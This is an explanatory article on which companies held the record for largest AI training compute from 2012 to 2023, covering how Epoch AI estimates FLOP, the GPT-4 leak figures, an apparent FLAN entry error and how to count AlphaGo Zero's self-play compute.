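# Which company ran the largest AI training runs, 2012 to 2023

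## The question and the usual answer

Around 2012, the largest publicly documented AI training run took about a billion billion arithmetic operations. By the spring of 2023, the largest took about twenty million times as many. The usual summary of who was ahead in those years is that Google and its subsidiary DeepMind led for much of the 2010s, and that OpenAI then overtook them with help from Microsoft. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) backs this summary with data.

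Forecasters care about this history because it is one of the few records of how long a lead in AI lasts and how quickly a newcomer can close a gap. More generally, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, says in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* that how much computing capacity exists, who owns it and who uses it all influence where AI goes. Epoch AI also notes that some regulatory frameworks single out models whose training took more than 10²³ operations. A regulator with such a rule needs to know which companies train models of that size and which soon will.

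Any such ranking covers only the runs that outsiders know something about, and that limit has become more serious since 2023. According to *Research and Development*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 survey of the field, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes, parameter counts or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems.

### Training and training compute

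A modern AI model is a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. To set them during training, the computer runs a batch of examples through the function, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, and shifts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. A large run repeats this for a great many batches. Some game-playing systems make their own examples by playing against themselves, a method called self-play, and those games can take more computing than adjusting the parameters does.

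Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. One such operation on numbers with a fractional part is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. The total doesn't measure speed, so a small cluster running for a year and a large one running for a week can reach the same figure. Because the totals are so large, researchers write them in powers of ten, where 2e25 FLOP means 2 followed by 25 zeros.

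According to Epoch AI's table of models, Google researchers trained the first Transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models, in 2017 on 8 chips with about 7.4e18 FLOP. The table lists OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 2.1e25 FLOP, nearly three million times as much, on some 25,000 chips.

People use compute as a stand-in for capability because the two tend to rise together. The link is tightest within a family of models built alike at different sizes, where researchers can predict from compute how much test scores will improve. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods guide to its database, explains that the prediction is less accurate between models with different data and training methods, though some correlation remains. Epoch AI trusts the correlation enough that it sometimes estimates a model's undisclosed training compute from its test scores.

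Training compute is of little use for comparing the capability of different kinds of system. A program that plays Go and one that translates French may have used similar amounts of compute, but there is no sensible way to say which is more capable. A record run is good evidence of how much computing an organisation could assemble and chose to use on one model, but weaker evidence of how good the model was.

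### The organisations

Google Brain was Google's in-house group for deep learning, the training of large networks with many layers. Google Research did other AI work. Google also designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, for its data centres.

DeepMind is a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. It became known for systems that learned to play games, especially the AlphaGo series of Go programs. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind.

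OpenAI started in 2015. Its early large runs included training a system to play the video game Dota 2, and the company later concentrated on the GPT series of language models. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner since 2019, runs one of the largest cloud computing businesses and also trains models in its own research laboratories. NVIDIA sells most of the GPUs, the chips that nearly everyone outside Google uses to train neural networks. It has also trained large language models, partly to show what its hardware can do. Meta, called Facebook until 2021, has a long-standing research laboratory and released the LLaMA language models.

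### The 2023 study

Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen all worked at Epoch AI, then called Epoch, and Besiroglu also worked at MIT FutureTech. They compared companies not only by training runs but also by publications, citations and how often developers of large language models had adopted each company's technical innovations. For the publications, they used 66,175 works from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly papers.

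The compute figures came from Epoch AI's own database, which began with the research for its paper *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*. That paper gave compute figures for just over 120 milestone systems. The database had 818 entries by the time of the 2023 study and now has more than 3,500. Cottier and colleagues described it as the most comprehensive public account of training compute, which was probably right. Most later rankings also use it, so an error in its figures tends to appear in them too.

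The comparison of training runs covers the ten companies with the largest publicly announced runs as of June 1, 2023: Google, Microsoft, DeepMind, Baidu, Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA, Huawei, Yandex and Anthropic. The chart also includes two models from July 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's LLaMA 2, because the cutoff applied only to the choice of companies. Universities were not compared, so none could appear as a leader.

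They counted DeepMind separately from Google throughout, on the grounds that it had historically had a good deal of operational independence from Alphabet, the parent company of both. This choice is defensible, but it greatly affects how often the lead seems to change.

On training compute they reported the following.

- Google's AI labs led for much of the 2010s.
- OpenAI then rapidly matched the frontier that DeepMind had set with the AlphaGo systems, and its scaling had help from the partnership with Microsoft.
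- GPT-4, at an estimated 2e25 FLOP, held the record at the time of writing.
- Google's largest publicly announced run grew about 10 million-fold over 11 years, and those of OpenAI and Meta about a million-fold in six.
- Meta had always trailed the frontier. Its narrowest gap was about sixfold, in May 2022.
- Anthropic, a company that dates only from 2021, had reached about 4e24 FLOP with Claude 2, the third-largest run to date and not far behind the 7e24 of Google's PaLM 2.

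Google's largest training runs grew ten-million-fold over 11 years, or a little over fourfold a year. OpenAI's and Meta's grew a million-fold in six years, or tenfold a year. For notable machine-learning systems in general, the paper cites growth of about 4,000-fold in six years, or about fourfold a year. So Google's largest runs grew at roughly the pace of the whole field, while OpenAI's and Meta's grew much faster.

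Much of that difference comes from where the companies started. If OpenAI's compute grew a million-fold and ended at 2e25 FLOP, it began near 2e19, around 2017. The year before, Google had published a translation system that took 6.6e21 FLOP on Epoch AI's present estimate, more than 300 times as much. A company that starts that far behind can multiply its compute very quickly by spending what its rivals already spend. Only the last part of the growth, past the existing record, required training at a new scale. The tenfold yearly rate therefore measures catching up, and projecting it forward from the frontier would produce a badly wrong forecast.

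The study's other measures gave a different order. Google and Microsoft led in total publications and citations. OpenAI published 163 papers, the fewest of the 23 companies compared, though its papers were heavily cited on average. Among ten of the largest language models, the study counted 55 adoptions of innovations from Google, 19 from OpenAI and 13 from Meta. The count excludes GPT-4 for lack of public information, and the choice of innovations was, by the study's own account, somewhat arbitrary. Even so, the company with the largest training run in 2023 had clearly not contributed most of the methods.

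### The list of leaders

The study's chart of training runs labels eight changes of leader. The developers and dates below come from Epoch AI's database.

| Model | What it does | Developer | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPNet | Classifies images | Microsoft, with two Chinese universities | June 2014 |
| Seq2Seq LSTM | Translates text | Google | September 2014 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Plays Go | DeepMind | October 2015 |
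| GNMT | Translates text | Google | September 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | Plays Go | DeepMind | 2017 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG 530B | Generates text | Microsoft and NVIDIA | October 2021 |
| PaLM (540B) | Generates text | Google | April 2022 |
| GPT-4 | Generates text | OpenAI | March 2023 |

The chart begins in 2012, two years before the first of these. A change of leader means another company led before, most likely Google. In Epoch AI's current table, the largest training run by a company in 2012 or 2013 is a Google language model from January 2013, which used 2.6e18 FLOP, compared with 3.4e18 for SPPNet.

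The leads varied widely in length. Microsoft's first lead lasted under three months. DeepMind's second lasted about four years, from 2017 to October 2021, and the lead then changed three times in a year and a half.

Three of the changes also depend on treating DeepMind as a separate company from Google. Between September 2014 and 2017 the lead went from Google to DeepMind, back to Google, and then to DeepMind again. Counting the two as one company removes these changes and leaves five: Microsoft, Google, Microsoft with NVIDIA, Google, OpenAI. By these labels DeepMind led for more than three years of the 2010s, so the claim that Google's labs led for much of that decade is much stronger if DeepMind counts as one of them.

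OpenAI appears only once on the study's list, at the very end, though the usual summary can suggest that it took the lead early and kept it. Microsoft held the record before its partner OpenAI did, and Google regained it for eleven months before GPT-4. OpenAI did not keep the record for long. Epoch AI now estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2023, took 5.0e25 FLOP to train, more than twice its estimate for GPT-4.

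GPT-3 is surprisingly absent from the list of leaders. OpenAI published it in May 2020, and at about 3.1e23 FLOP it was the most compute-intensive language model up to then. The chart labels it, but apparently as one of the "other notable systems" in the legend, along with LLaMA 2 and Claude 2, and not as a change of leader. LLaMA 2 and Claude 2 didn't take the lead because GPT-4 was already out and far larger. GPT-3 presumably missed the list because the database then had a DeepMind run at about the same level or slightly above it. That would also explain why the authors wrote that OpenAI had matched the frontier of the AlphaGo systems, and not that it had passed it.

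Cottier and colleagues acknowledged that the main weakness of their analysis was its reliance on public information, since a company might have trained something larger without announcing it. They noted that Epoch kept refining its estimates, but they expected any gaps or errors to be relatively minor and unlikely to change the overall picture of who led.

That expectation has not held up well for the years around AlphaGo. *Tracking large scale AI models*, an earlier Epoch AI account of the same data, lists AlphaGo Master and its successor AlphaGo Zero as the first two models above 1e23 FLOP. Epoch AI has since revised its database and now lists them at 3.4e20 and 6.5e20 FLOP, well below the translation system that AlphaGo Master had supposedly overtaken. On the revised figures, AlphaGo Master never held the record, and the usual answer for 2017 to 2021 no longer stands.

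## Estimating the compute of one training run

Nearly all figures for training compute are estimates, because developers rarely publish a total. Outsiders calculate one from what developers do publish, mostly by multiplication that anyone can repeat. Epoch AI's figure for AlphaGo Master was such an estimate, which is why Epoch could lower it by a factor of roughly 300.

In its methods guide, Epoch AI prefers some kinds of evidence to others. From most to least preferred, they are:

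1. a total that the developer reports;
2. a count of operations, which needs the model's size and the amount of data it trained on;
3. chip-time, meaning how many chips ran, for how long and how fast;
4. inference from the model's scores on standard tests, called benchmarks.

Counting a training run's operations is preferable to estimating them from chip-time, because the chip-time method usually requires guessing the chips' utilisation, the share of peak speed that the run achieved.

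### How the practice began

Counting operations and chip-time both go back to Amodei and Hernandez's *AI and compute*, which OpenAI published in May 2018. They estimated the compute used to train about 15 well-known systems and found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. They counted operations where a paper gave enough detail, fell back on chip-time for a sizeable minority, and used both methods where they could. Their unit was the petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day, or about 8.64e19 FLOP.

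For five systems they published both calculations, in petaflop/s-days:

| System | Counting | Chip-time |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (classifies images) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq (translates text) | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG (classifies images) | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 (transcribes speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural architecture search (designs networks) | 22 | 31 |

The chip-time estimates and the counts differ by at most a factor of about 1.4, within the factor of two to three that Amodei and Hernandez aimed for. This slightly overstates how well the methods agree, because Amodei and Hernandez assumed 33 per cent utilisation for most GPU runs but 50 per cent for Deep Speech 2. At 33 per cent, the chip-time estimate for Deep Speech 2 would have been only about half the count.

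Two methods can also give similar estimates that both leave out some of the compute. Both calculations put Seq2Seq, Google's 2014 translation model, near 8e18 FLOP, while Epoch AI now lists it at 5.6e19, about seven times as much. Much of the difference may be because Amodei and Hernandez left out ensembles, in which developers train several copies of a model and combine their answers.

Sevilla and colleagues adopted both methods for their 2022 paper on compute trends, which Epoch AI's database grew out of. They studied about ten times as many systems and found a doubling time closer to six months. They counted only the final training run of each system, because researchers rarely report how much compute they used for earlier experiments and failed attempts.

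### Counting operations

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a standard language model the count comes down to one line:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the computer multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. In the backward pass, it calculates how the error depends on each parameter and how it depends on the inputs to each layer. It needs the second calculation to carry the correction back to the previous layer. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four.

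Researchers still use the formula in this form. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, a February 2026 paper on models that read chemical notation, applies it to every model and reports the results in petaflop/s-days. The paper uses the formula rather than measured GPU time because running time varies with how engineers implement the training. It defines the token term as the number of tokens the model processes during training. That number can be larger or smaller than the dataset, because a developer may run through the same text twice or stop before the end.

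GPT-3 is the easiest large model to work through. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave it 175 billion parameters and trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15e23 FLOP

An appendix to the paper gives OpenAI's own figure as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which is 3.14e23 FLOP at 8.64e19 FLOP per petaflop/s-day. Brown and colleagues used the same formula with a slightly more exact parameter count of 174.6 billion, so the close match is not independent evidence. It confirms the inputs and the units, but little else.

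Many totals that developers report are also calculated by multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and the number of tokens. Meta stated 3.8e25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, and *Compute-intensive models*, a published table of Epoch AI's entries with comments on each, notes that 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion gives the same answer. A reported total belongs at the top of the list mainly because the developer knows the true number of parameters and tokens.

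The formula fails for some designs. In a sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so the estimate must include only those. The problem is milder for small models with large vocabularies, which keep many of their parameters in a lookup table that turns tokens into numbers. Looking up a token takes almost no arithmetic, so counting these parameters overstates the compute.

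The original Transformer, for example, had 213 million parameters and trained on about 7.5 billion tokens, so the formula gives 9.6e18 FLOP. Epoch AI also calculated the compute layer by layer and got 7.0e18. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 62 million parameters in the lookup tables. Without them, the formula gives 6.8e18. In a model the size of GPT-3, the lookup table holds too small a share of the parameters to matter.

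An estimate will be off by a factor of two if the estimator misses a difference in how operations are counted. Some papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while Epoch AI counts them as two, as chip makers do when they advertise speeds.

### Chip-time

When the developer describes the hardware, the estimate is:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

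For instance, OpenAI reported that training iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image-generating model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100 is an NVIDIA GPU with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP a second. Assuming 30 per cent utilisation, Epoch AI estimates that the run used 8.1e21 FLOP.

OpenAI supplied only the chip type and the 2,500 days for that calculation. Epoch AI assumed the utilisation and that OpenAI had trained with 16-bit numbers, as a large company probably would have done in 2020. The number format also affects the estimate, because chips work faster on shorter numbers. The paper on MedBERT, a medical model trained for a week on a single V100, does not give the number format, and Epoch AI reckons that this alone could change the answer fourfold.

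The two methods agree well when a run is well documented. Meta reported 1,720,320 GPU-hours for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Epoch AI's *Records*, a guide to the database's fields, multiplies those hours by the A100's peak of 312 trillion FLOP a second and an assumed 40 per cent utilisation to get 7.7e23 FLOP. Counting the operations for 2 trillion tokens gives 8.4e23 FLOP, about 9 per cent more.

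Utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic, is usually the weakest input. Epoch AI has a value for only 63 of its 3,731 models. For the rest, estimators have to assume one, and their assumptions have changed. Amodei and Hernandez usually assumed 33 per cent in 2018, while Sevilla and colleagues often assumed 10 per cent in 2022. Epoch AI now treats 30 to 50 per cent as typical of large runs. An estimate made in 2022 could therefore be about a third of one made in 2018 for the same chips running for the same number of days, even with no new information about the run.

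Sometimes the reported hardware was used for a different run. For Google's 2016 translation system, GNMT, Amodei and Hernandez started from 96 GPUs running for nine days, which at 33 per cent utilisation is about 2.1e20 FLOP. But those figures described a research version. Google trained the production version on 100 to 1,000 times as much data, in one pass instead of ten, so it needed perhaps 10 to 100 times the compute. Amodei and Hernandez multiplied by the geometric mean of 10 and 100, about 32, to get 6.6e21 FLOP, which is still the figure in Epoch AI's table. The uncertainty in that multiplier alone would allow anything from 2e21 to 2e22 FLOP.

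Anyone estimating a recent model's compute also has to use wide ranges for the number of chips and the length of the run. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days, relying partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona.

### GPT-4

OpenAI published no technical details from which to estimate GPT-4's training compute. Its technical report omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute and any description of the dataset, citing competition and safety. *GPT 4*, a reference page on the website LifeArchitect, reproduces that passage of the report.

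The inputs come from leaked details of GPT-4 and its training, which Patel and Wong (2023) published in July in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* for SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry. They attributed their information to many sources but named none in the free part of the article. The figures were for paying subscribers, and most people saw them in summaries. OpenAI has not confirmed the figures.

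| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 25,000 A100 GPUs | Patel and Wong |
| Duration | 90 to 100 days | Patel and Wong |
| Utilisation | 32 to 36 per cent | Patel and Wong |
| Peak speed per chip | 312 trillion FLOP/s | NVIDIA's published specification |

Online discussion also credited the chip count to a JP Morgan research note, which may or may not be a separate source. An Epoch AI analysis of how many such runs a modern data centre could do (Lee, 2025) uses the same duration for the original run, 90 to 100 days.

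With the middle value of each range, the calculation is:

25,000 × 95 days × 86,400 seconds × 312 trillion × 0.34 ≈ 2.2e25 FLOP

The low ends of the ranges give 1.9e25 and the high ends 2.4e25, and Epoch AI's 2.1e25 lies between them.

Summaries of the leak also gave a total of 2.15e25 FLOP. Dividing that total by what 25,000 A100s could do at peak speed in 90 to 100 days gives a utilisation of 32 to 35 per cent, almost exactly the leaked range. So someone probably calculated the utilisation from the total. If so, an estimate that uses this utilisation was bound to match the total, and their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

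The total can be checked by counting operations. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked*, a news report on the same leak, put the training data at about 13 trillion tokens. For a total of 2.15e25 FLOP, each token would have to pass through about 276 billion parameters, which is plausible because Patel and Wong described a sparse model with more than a trillion parameters in all. This shows only that the leak is internally consistent, since the figures for tokens, chips and duration all came from it.

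Epoch AI's *Compute-intensive models* gives a 90 per cent range of 8.2e24 to 4.4e25 FLOP for GPT-4, far wider than the leaked inputs alone would suggest. Epoch AI notes that this estimate is based on much less information than most in the database.

### Benchmark scores and Gemini Ultra

If the developer discloses neither the data nor the hardware, researchers can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Epoch AI collects scores for models whose compute it knows. For each available benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, because scores start low, climb, and then flatten near the maximum. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the score of the model in question, and takes the median of these estimates.

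To test the procedure, Epoch AI hid the known compute of several models and estimated it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Llama 3 405B was 2.6e25 FLOP, about two-thirds of the true 3.8e25. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6e24 FLOP, more than four times the true 1.0e24.

These errors happen because an estimator who looks only at the scores will mistake better data or methods for a bigger training run. Methods improve every year, so the error grows as the unknown model and the comparison models get further apart in time. Epoch AI restricts the comparison to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro this way because the model came out later than the others, so the estimate would probably have been too high.

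Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0e25 FLOP, combines the model's benchmark results with what its staff call "guesstimates" about the hardware. Google DeepMind trained the model on TPU v4 chips, and on more chips than the 16,384 that Meta later used for Llama 3.1 405B, but Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind did not report the exact details. The entry in *Compute-intensive models* lists 57,000 chips.

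That chip count is compatible with the total. A TPU v4 peaks at about 275 trillion FLOP a second, so 57,000 of them at 40 per cent utilisation would reach 5.0e25 FLOP in about three months, a normal length for a run of that size. But nobody outside Google knows the duration or the utilisation, and other reasonable guesses would raise or lower the total by half or more.

### FLAN and LaMDA

Counting gives a wrong estimate if the number of tokens is wrong, and Epoch AI's current table appears to contain such an error. It lists two Google models, LaMDA, a conversational model, at 3.6e23 FLOP, and FLAN 137B at 2.0e24 FLOP, more than five times as much.

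Yet Google made FLAN by taking the 137-billion-parameter model it had pretrained for LaMDA and training it further on tasks phrased as instructions (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*). This further training took 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each. Counting the operations gives about 2e20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of LaMDA's total. Epoch AI's rules include the compute of a pretrained base model, so its entries for FLAN and LaMDA ought to be almost equal.

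The FLAN figure matches 6 × 137 billion parameters × 2.49 trillion tokens, or 2.05e24 FLOP. Wei and colleagues give 2.49 trillion tokens as the size of the text collection, but they do not state how much of it the model processed.

The training compute reported for LaMDA matches an estimate from chip-time. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan et al., 2022) reports using 1,024 TPU v3 chips for about 57.7 days at 56.5 per cent utilisation. Multiplying these figures by the chip's peak speed of 123 trillion FLOP a second gives 3.55e23 FLOP, the total stated in the paper. The paper presents 123 trillion as the speed achieved, so a reader could mistakenly leave out the utilisation and get 6.3e23 FLOP.

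*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives a third figure, listing the largest LaMDA model with 674 billion training tokens and 5.54e23 FLOP. All three figures can be tested against the reported hardware.

| Figure | Training tokens | FLOP | Utilisation needed on the reported chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's entry for FLAN | 2.49 trillion | 2.0e24 | about 325 per cent |
| *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* | 674 billion | 5.5e23 | 88 per cent |
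| Thoppilan and colleagues | about 430 billion (implied) | 3.55e23 | 56.5 per cent |

Those 1,024 chips could not have carried out 2.0e24 FLOP in 57.7 days, because they would have had to exceed their peak speed. A utilisation of 88 per cent is possible in principle, but it is far above what large runs achieve and is inconsistent with the rate Google reported.

FLAN's base model probably came from the LaMDA run rather than a longer one, since both papers give 451 megawatt-hours for pretraining. The number of steps also fits. Wei and colleagues put their 30,000 tuning steps at less than 2 per cent of the pretraining steps. LaMDA's batches held 256,000 tokens, so 430 billion tokens would take about 1.7 million steps, of which 30,000 is 1.8 per cent. With 2.49 trillion tokens, the share would be 0.3 per cent, and "less than 2%" would be an odd way to describe it.

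So the chip-time estimate is much better supported here, and FLAN's entry should be about 3.6e23. The model was apparently trained on only about a sixth of the text that Google had collected. Without this correction, a list of record runs would put FLAN, at 2.0e24, above every run before PaLM.

Electricity use helps identify a training run but is a poor guide to its compute. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson et al., 2021) estimates that training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours. That is nearly three times as much as LaMDA's training used, although LaMDA's took slightly more FLOP.

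### Confidence labels

Epoch AI gives its compute estimates one of three main confidence labels. A "Confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" one within a factor of about 30. Epoch AI intends these as 90 per cent ranges, so one estimate in ten may fall outside its range even if the labels are right.

Epoch AI staff choose the label based on what they had to assume. A total reported by the developer is Confident. So is a chip-time estimate that lacks only the utilisation, because the usual range of 30 to 50 per cent leaves little room for error. The guide uses MedBERT, whose number format is unknown, as an example of an estimate that may be only Likely. Estimates based almost entirely on plausible ranges are Speculative, and Epoch AI lists leaks, benchmark scores and vague statements such as "months" of training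 as typical grounds for them.

A run recorded at 3e23 FLOP with the best label, Confident, could have used 1e23 or 9e23. Two runs with similar estimates may therefore be in the wrong order even when both are labeled Confident.

The label also reflects whichever of training compute, number of parameters and dataset size is least certain. A model with well-documented compute can therefore get a poor label because its dataset size is unknown. GPT-4 is labelled Speculative, which taken literally would put its compute anywhere from 7e23 to 6.5e26 FLOP. Epoch AI's own range for GPT-4 is far narrower, and where a record has such a range, it is a better guide than the label.

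The labels account for missing information but not for mistakes. FLAN's figure is more than five times the correct value because a reliable formula was applied to the wrong number.

### How Epoch AI builds the database

The database includes only models that are reliably documented, learn from data, and have actually been trained. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the guide to what the database covers, lists further criteria for notable models. A notable model must have at least one of these: more than 5,000 citations, a training cost above a million dollars, more than a million monthly users, the best result of its time on a recognised task, or similar historical importance. For the most expensive models, the cost threshold is 1 per cent of the costliest run to date if that is more than a million dollars. If a developer released several sizes of one model, Epoch AI prefers the one that took the most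 compute to train.

Epoch AI finds models in literature reviews, conference papers, company announcements and news coverage, and runs an automated search for new releases every week. It searched more systematically for its 2024 list of models above 1e23 FLOP. It checked the top model on every benchmark with more than 100 results in Papers With Code, a public catalogue of research papers and their software, and went through large models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. It also searched in 15 languages besides English, reading the first 100 results for several keywords in each. The searches in Chinese were especially productive and turned up many large models the team had never heard of.

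That search found 81 models with an estimate above 1e23 FLOP. Another 86 might belong on the list, but their developers had published too little to tell. Epoch AI has a compute figure for 1,429 of the 3,731 models in the whole database, or 38 per cent.

Coverage is also uneven over time. Epoch AI considers it most thorough for language and vision models since 2018, with 1,801 and 536 entries respectively. It describes coverage from 2010 to 2018 as fair but less thorough, with 131 language models and 152 vision models. A large run from 2014 is therefore more likely to be missing than one from 2021, particularly if it was for a commercial product whose maker never wrote a paper about it. Coverage of other fields, such as audio, is probably worse.

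## Deciding what counts, whose run it was and when

To rank training runs by compute, we have to decide which computation counts as part of each run, which organisation to credit, and which date to assign it. For some runs, these decisions matter far more than any error in the compute estimate. AlphaGo Zero, for example, used either 6.5e20 FLOP or about 3e23 FLOP, depending on what counts as training.

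### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned only from games against itself, whereas DeepMind's earlier Go programs learned at first from games between people. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the program's single neural network, which takes a board position and gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The program combines the network with a search that looks ahead before every move. Training repeated the following cycle.

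1. To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. Each one follows moves that look good or that the search has rarely tried, until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position once, and the program updates its opinion of every move on the way there.
2. The program plays one of the moves that the simulations tried most often, and stores the share of simulations that went to each move.
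3. When the game ends, the program attaches the result to every position in it.
4. On separate machines, training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the stored shares and its estimate of the winner comes closer to the real result.
5. After every 1,000 updates, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55 per cent of them, it takes over the self-play.

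The search plays better than the network does alone, so the network always has something better to imitate. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program improves a little in each cycle, and its stronger games then make the network more accurate. Silver and colleagues also found that the finished network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four.

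### Two totals for the same run

The final version of AlphaGo Zero trained for about 40 days. In that time it played 29 million games, and DeepMind updated the network 3.1 million times, using 2,048 positions each time.

The cost of evaluating one position follows from the network's design. It had 40 blocks, each with two convolutional layers, which pass small filters over the board. Each layer applied 256 filters, three points wide and three high, to 256 channels of input at all 361 points:

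2 × 361 × 9 × 256 × 256 ≈ 4.3e8 FLOP

Eighty such layers take about 3.4e10 FLOP. If a typical game has 200 moves, the self-play comes to:

29 million games × 200 moves × 1,600 simulations × 3.4e10 ≈ 3.2e23 FLOP

With the backward pass included, an update costs three times as much per position, so the updates come to:

3.1 million batches × 2,048 positions × 3 × 3.4e10 ≈ 6.5e20 FLOP

Self-play took nearly 500 times as much compute as training the network on the resulting positions, almost entirely because of the search. Generating a position took 1,600 passes through the network, while learning from it took the equivalent of three. The run generated about 5.8 billion positions and trained on 6.3 billion, so on average it used each position about once.

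The self-play total is rougher than the update total. A 2018 blog post, *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, assumed 211 moves a game, which would raise the self-play total to 3.3e23 FLOP. Some simulations end in finished games that the network doesn't need to evaluate, which would lower it. The test games between old and new networks would add about 4 per cent, or 1.3e22 FLOP, some 20 times as much as all the updates. DeepMind had also done a three-day run with a smaller network, which helped it to tune the search. Those games would add less than a tenth, but the usual convention is to count only the final run.

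The hardware gives a partial check on both totals. Silver and colleagues ran the updates on 64 GPUs, so 6.5e20 FLOP over 40 days works out at 2.9 trillion FLOP per second for each GPU. That is almost exactly the rate Amodei and Hernandez assumed for the K80, a common data-centre GPU of the time.

DeepMind did not publish how many machines played the games. Each move took about 0.4 seconds, so if every machine played one game at a time, the run needed about 670 machines running continuously. If each had four TPUs, like the machine that played the test matches, the run used about 2,700 chips. Each machine would have performed 136 trillion operations a second, or 37 per cent of the peak of four first-generation TPUs, which is a normal utilisation. Those chips calculate with 8-bit integers, so the operations would not be floating-point. For older models, Epoch AI counts integer operations as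 equivalent to floating-point ones, without adjusting for their lower precision.

OpenAI's 2018 analysis evidently counted the compute used to play AlphaGo Zero's training games. Its chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, shows AlphaGo Zero using 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. AlexNet took 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, which puts AlphaGo Zero at about 1,700 petaflop/s-days, or 1.5e23 FLOP. The appendix doesn't show the calculation for AlphaGo Zero, but the network updates alone would be under 8 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI's total is about half the one above, which is within its stated margin.

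### Epoch AI's revision

Epoch AI's old estimates for AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both above 1e23 FLOP, are possible only if they include the compute used for self-play. In April 2024, Epoch AI still said the two had used over ten times as much compute as any earlier model. Its current estimate for AlphaGo Zero, 6.5e20 FLOP, matches a calculation that counts only the updates to the network, to two significant figures.

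Epoch AI's guides do not explain the change, and none of the three entries in its *Changelog*, dated June 2024 to July 2025, mentions AlphaGo or self-play. The likeliest basis is the definition of training compute in Epoch AI's guide to the database's fields, which says to calculate it from "GPU-hours or backpropagation gradient updates". Read literally, the part about updates excludes self-play. But the *Epoch Database Guide* already had the same wording in early 2024, when AlphaGo Zero still had the larger figure. So the definition did not change, and Epoch AI probably began applying it more strictly to these entries. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but the two figures are very unlikely to agree for any other reason.

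The present figure for AlphaGo Master, 3.4e20, is harder to check. According to Silver and colleagues, Master had the same network architecture, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero, but it began with human games and also used hand-made features of the board. They do not say how many games and updates Master's training took, as they do for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI probably scaled Master's figure from the AlphaGo Zero entry, because it is roughly half of AlphaGo Zero's in both the old and new figures. If so, the Master figure depends on a guess about how long it trained, however self-play is counted.

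### Whether self-play should count

The best reason to count the games is that AlphaGo Zero could not have learned without them. During the games, the search found better moves than the network would have chosen alone, and the updates taught the network to imitate them. DeepMind also generated the games during the run, with the network it was training, rather than using an existing dataset. Anyone repeating the run would have to generate them again, which most research groups couldn't afford. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* put the price of repeating the experiments in the AlphaGo Zero paper at about $35 million in computing power.

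The main argument for counting only the updates is that it makes runs comparable. Estimates of an image classifier's compute leave out the work of taking the photographs. If generating data did count, a Go network trained on self-play would have a total some 500 times higher than an identical network trained on human games with the same number of updates, because the human games add no FLOP. Update compute is a better measure of how much training the network itself received, and outsiders can usually calculate it from fewer assumptions.

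If the compute used to generate training data counts toward a run, it is also hard to decide where to stop counting. A language model may learn partly from text that an earlier model wrote, and developers rarely publish how much compute it took to produce that text. A workable rule would be to include the compute for data that a model generates during its own training, and to exclude the compute for data that existed before the run began. This rule would clearly include AlphaGo Zero's games.

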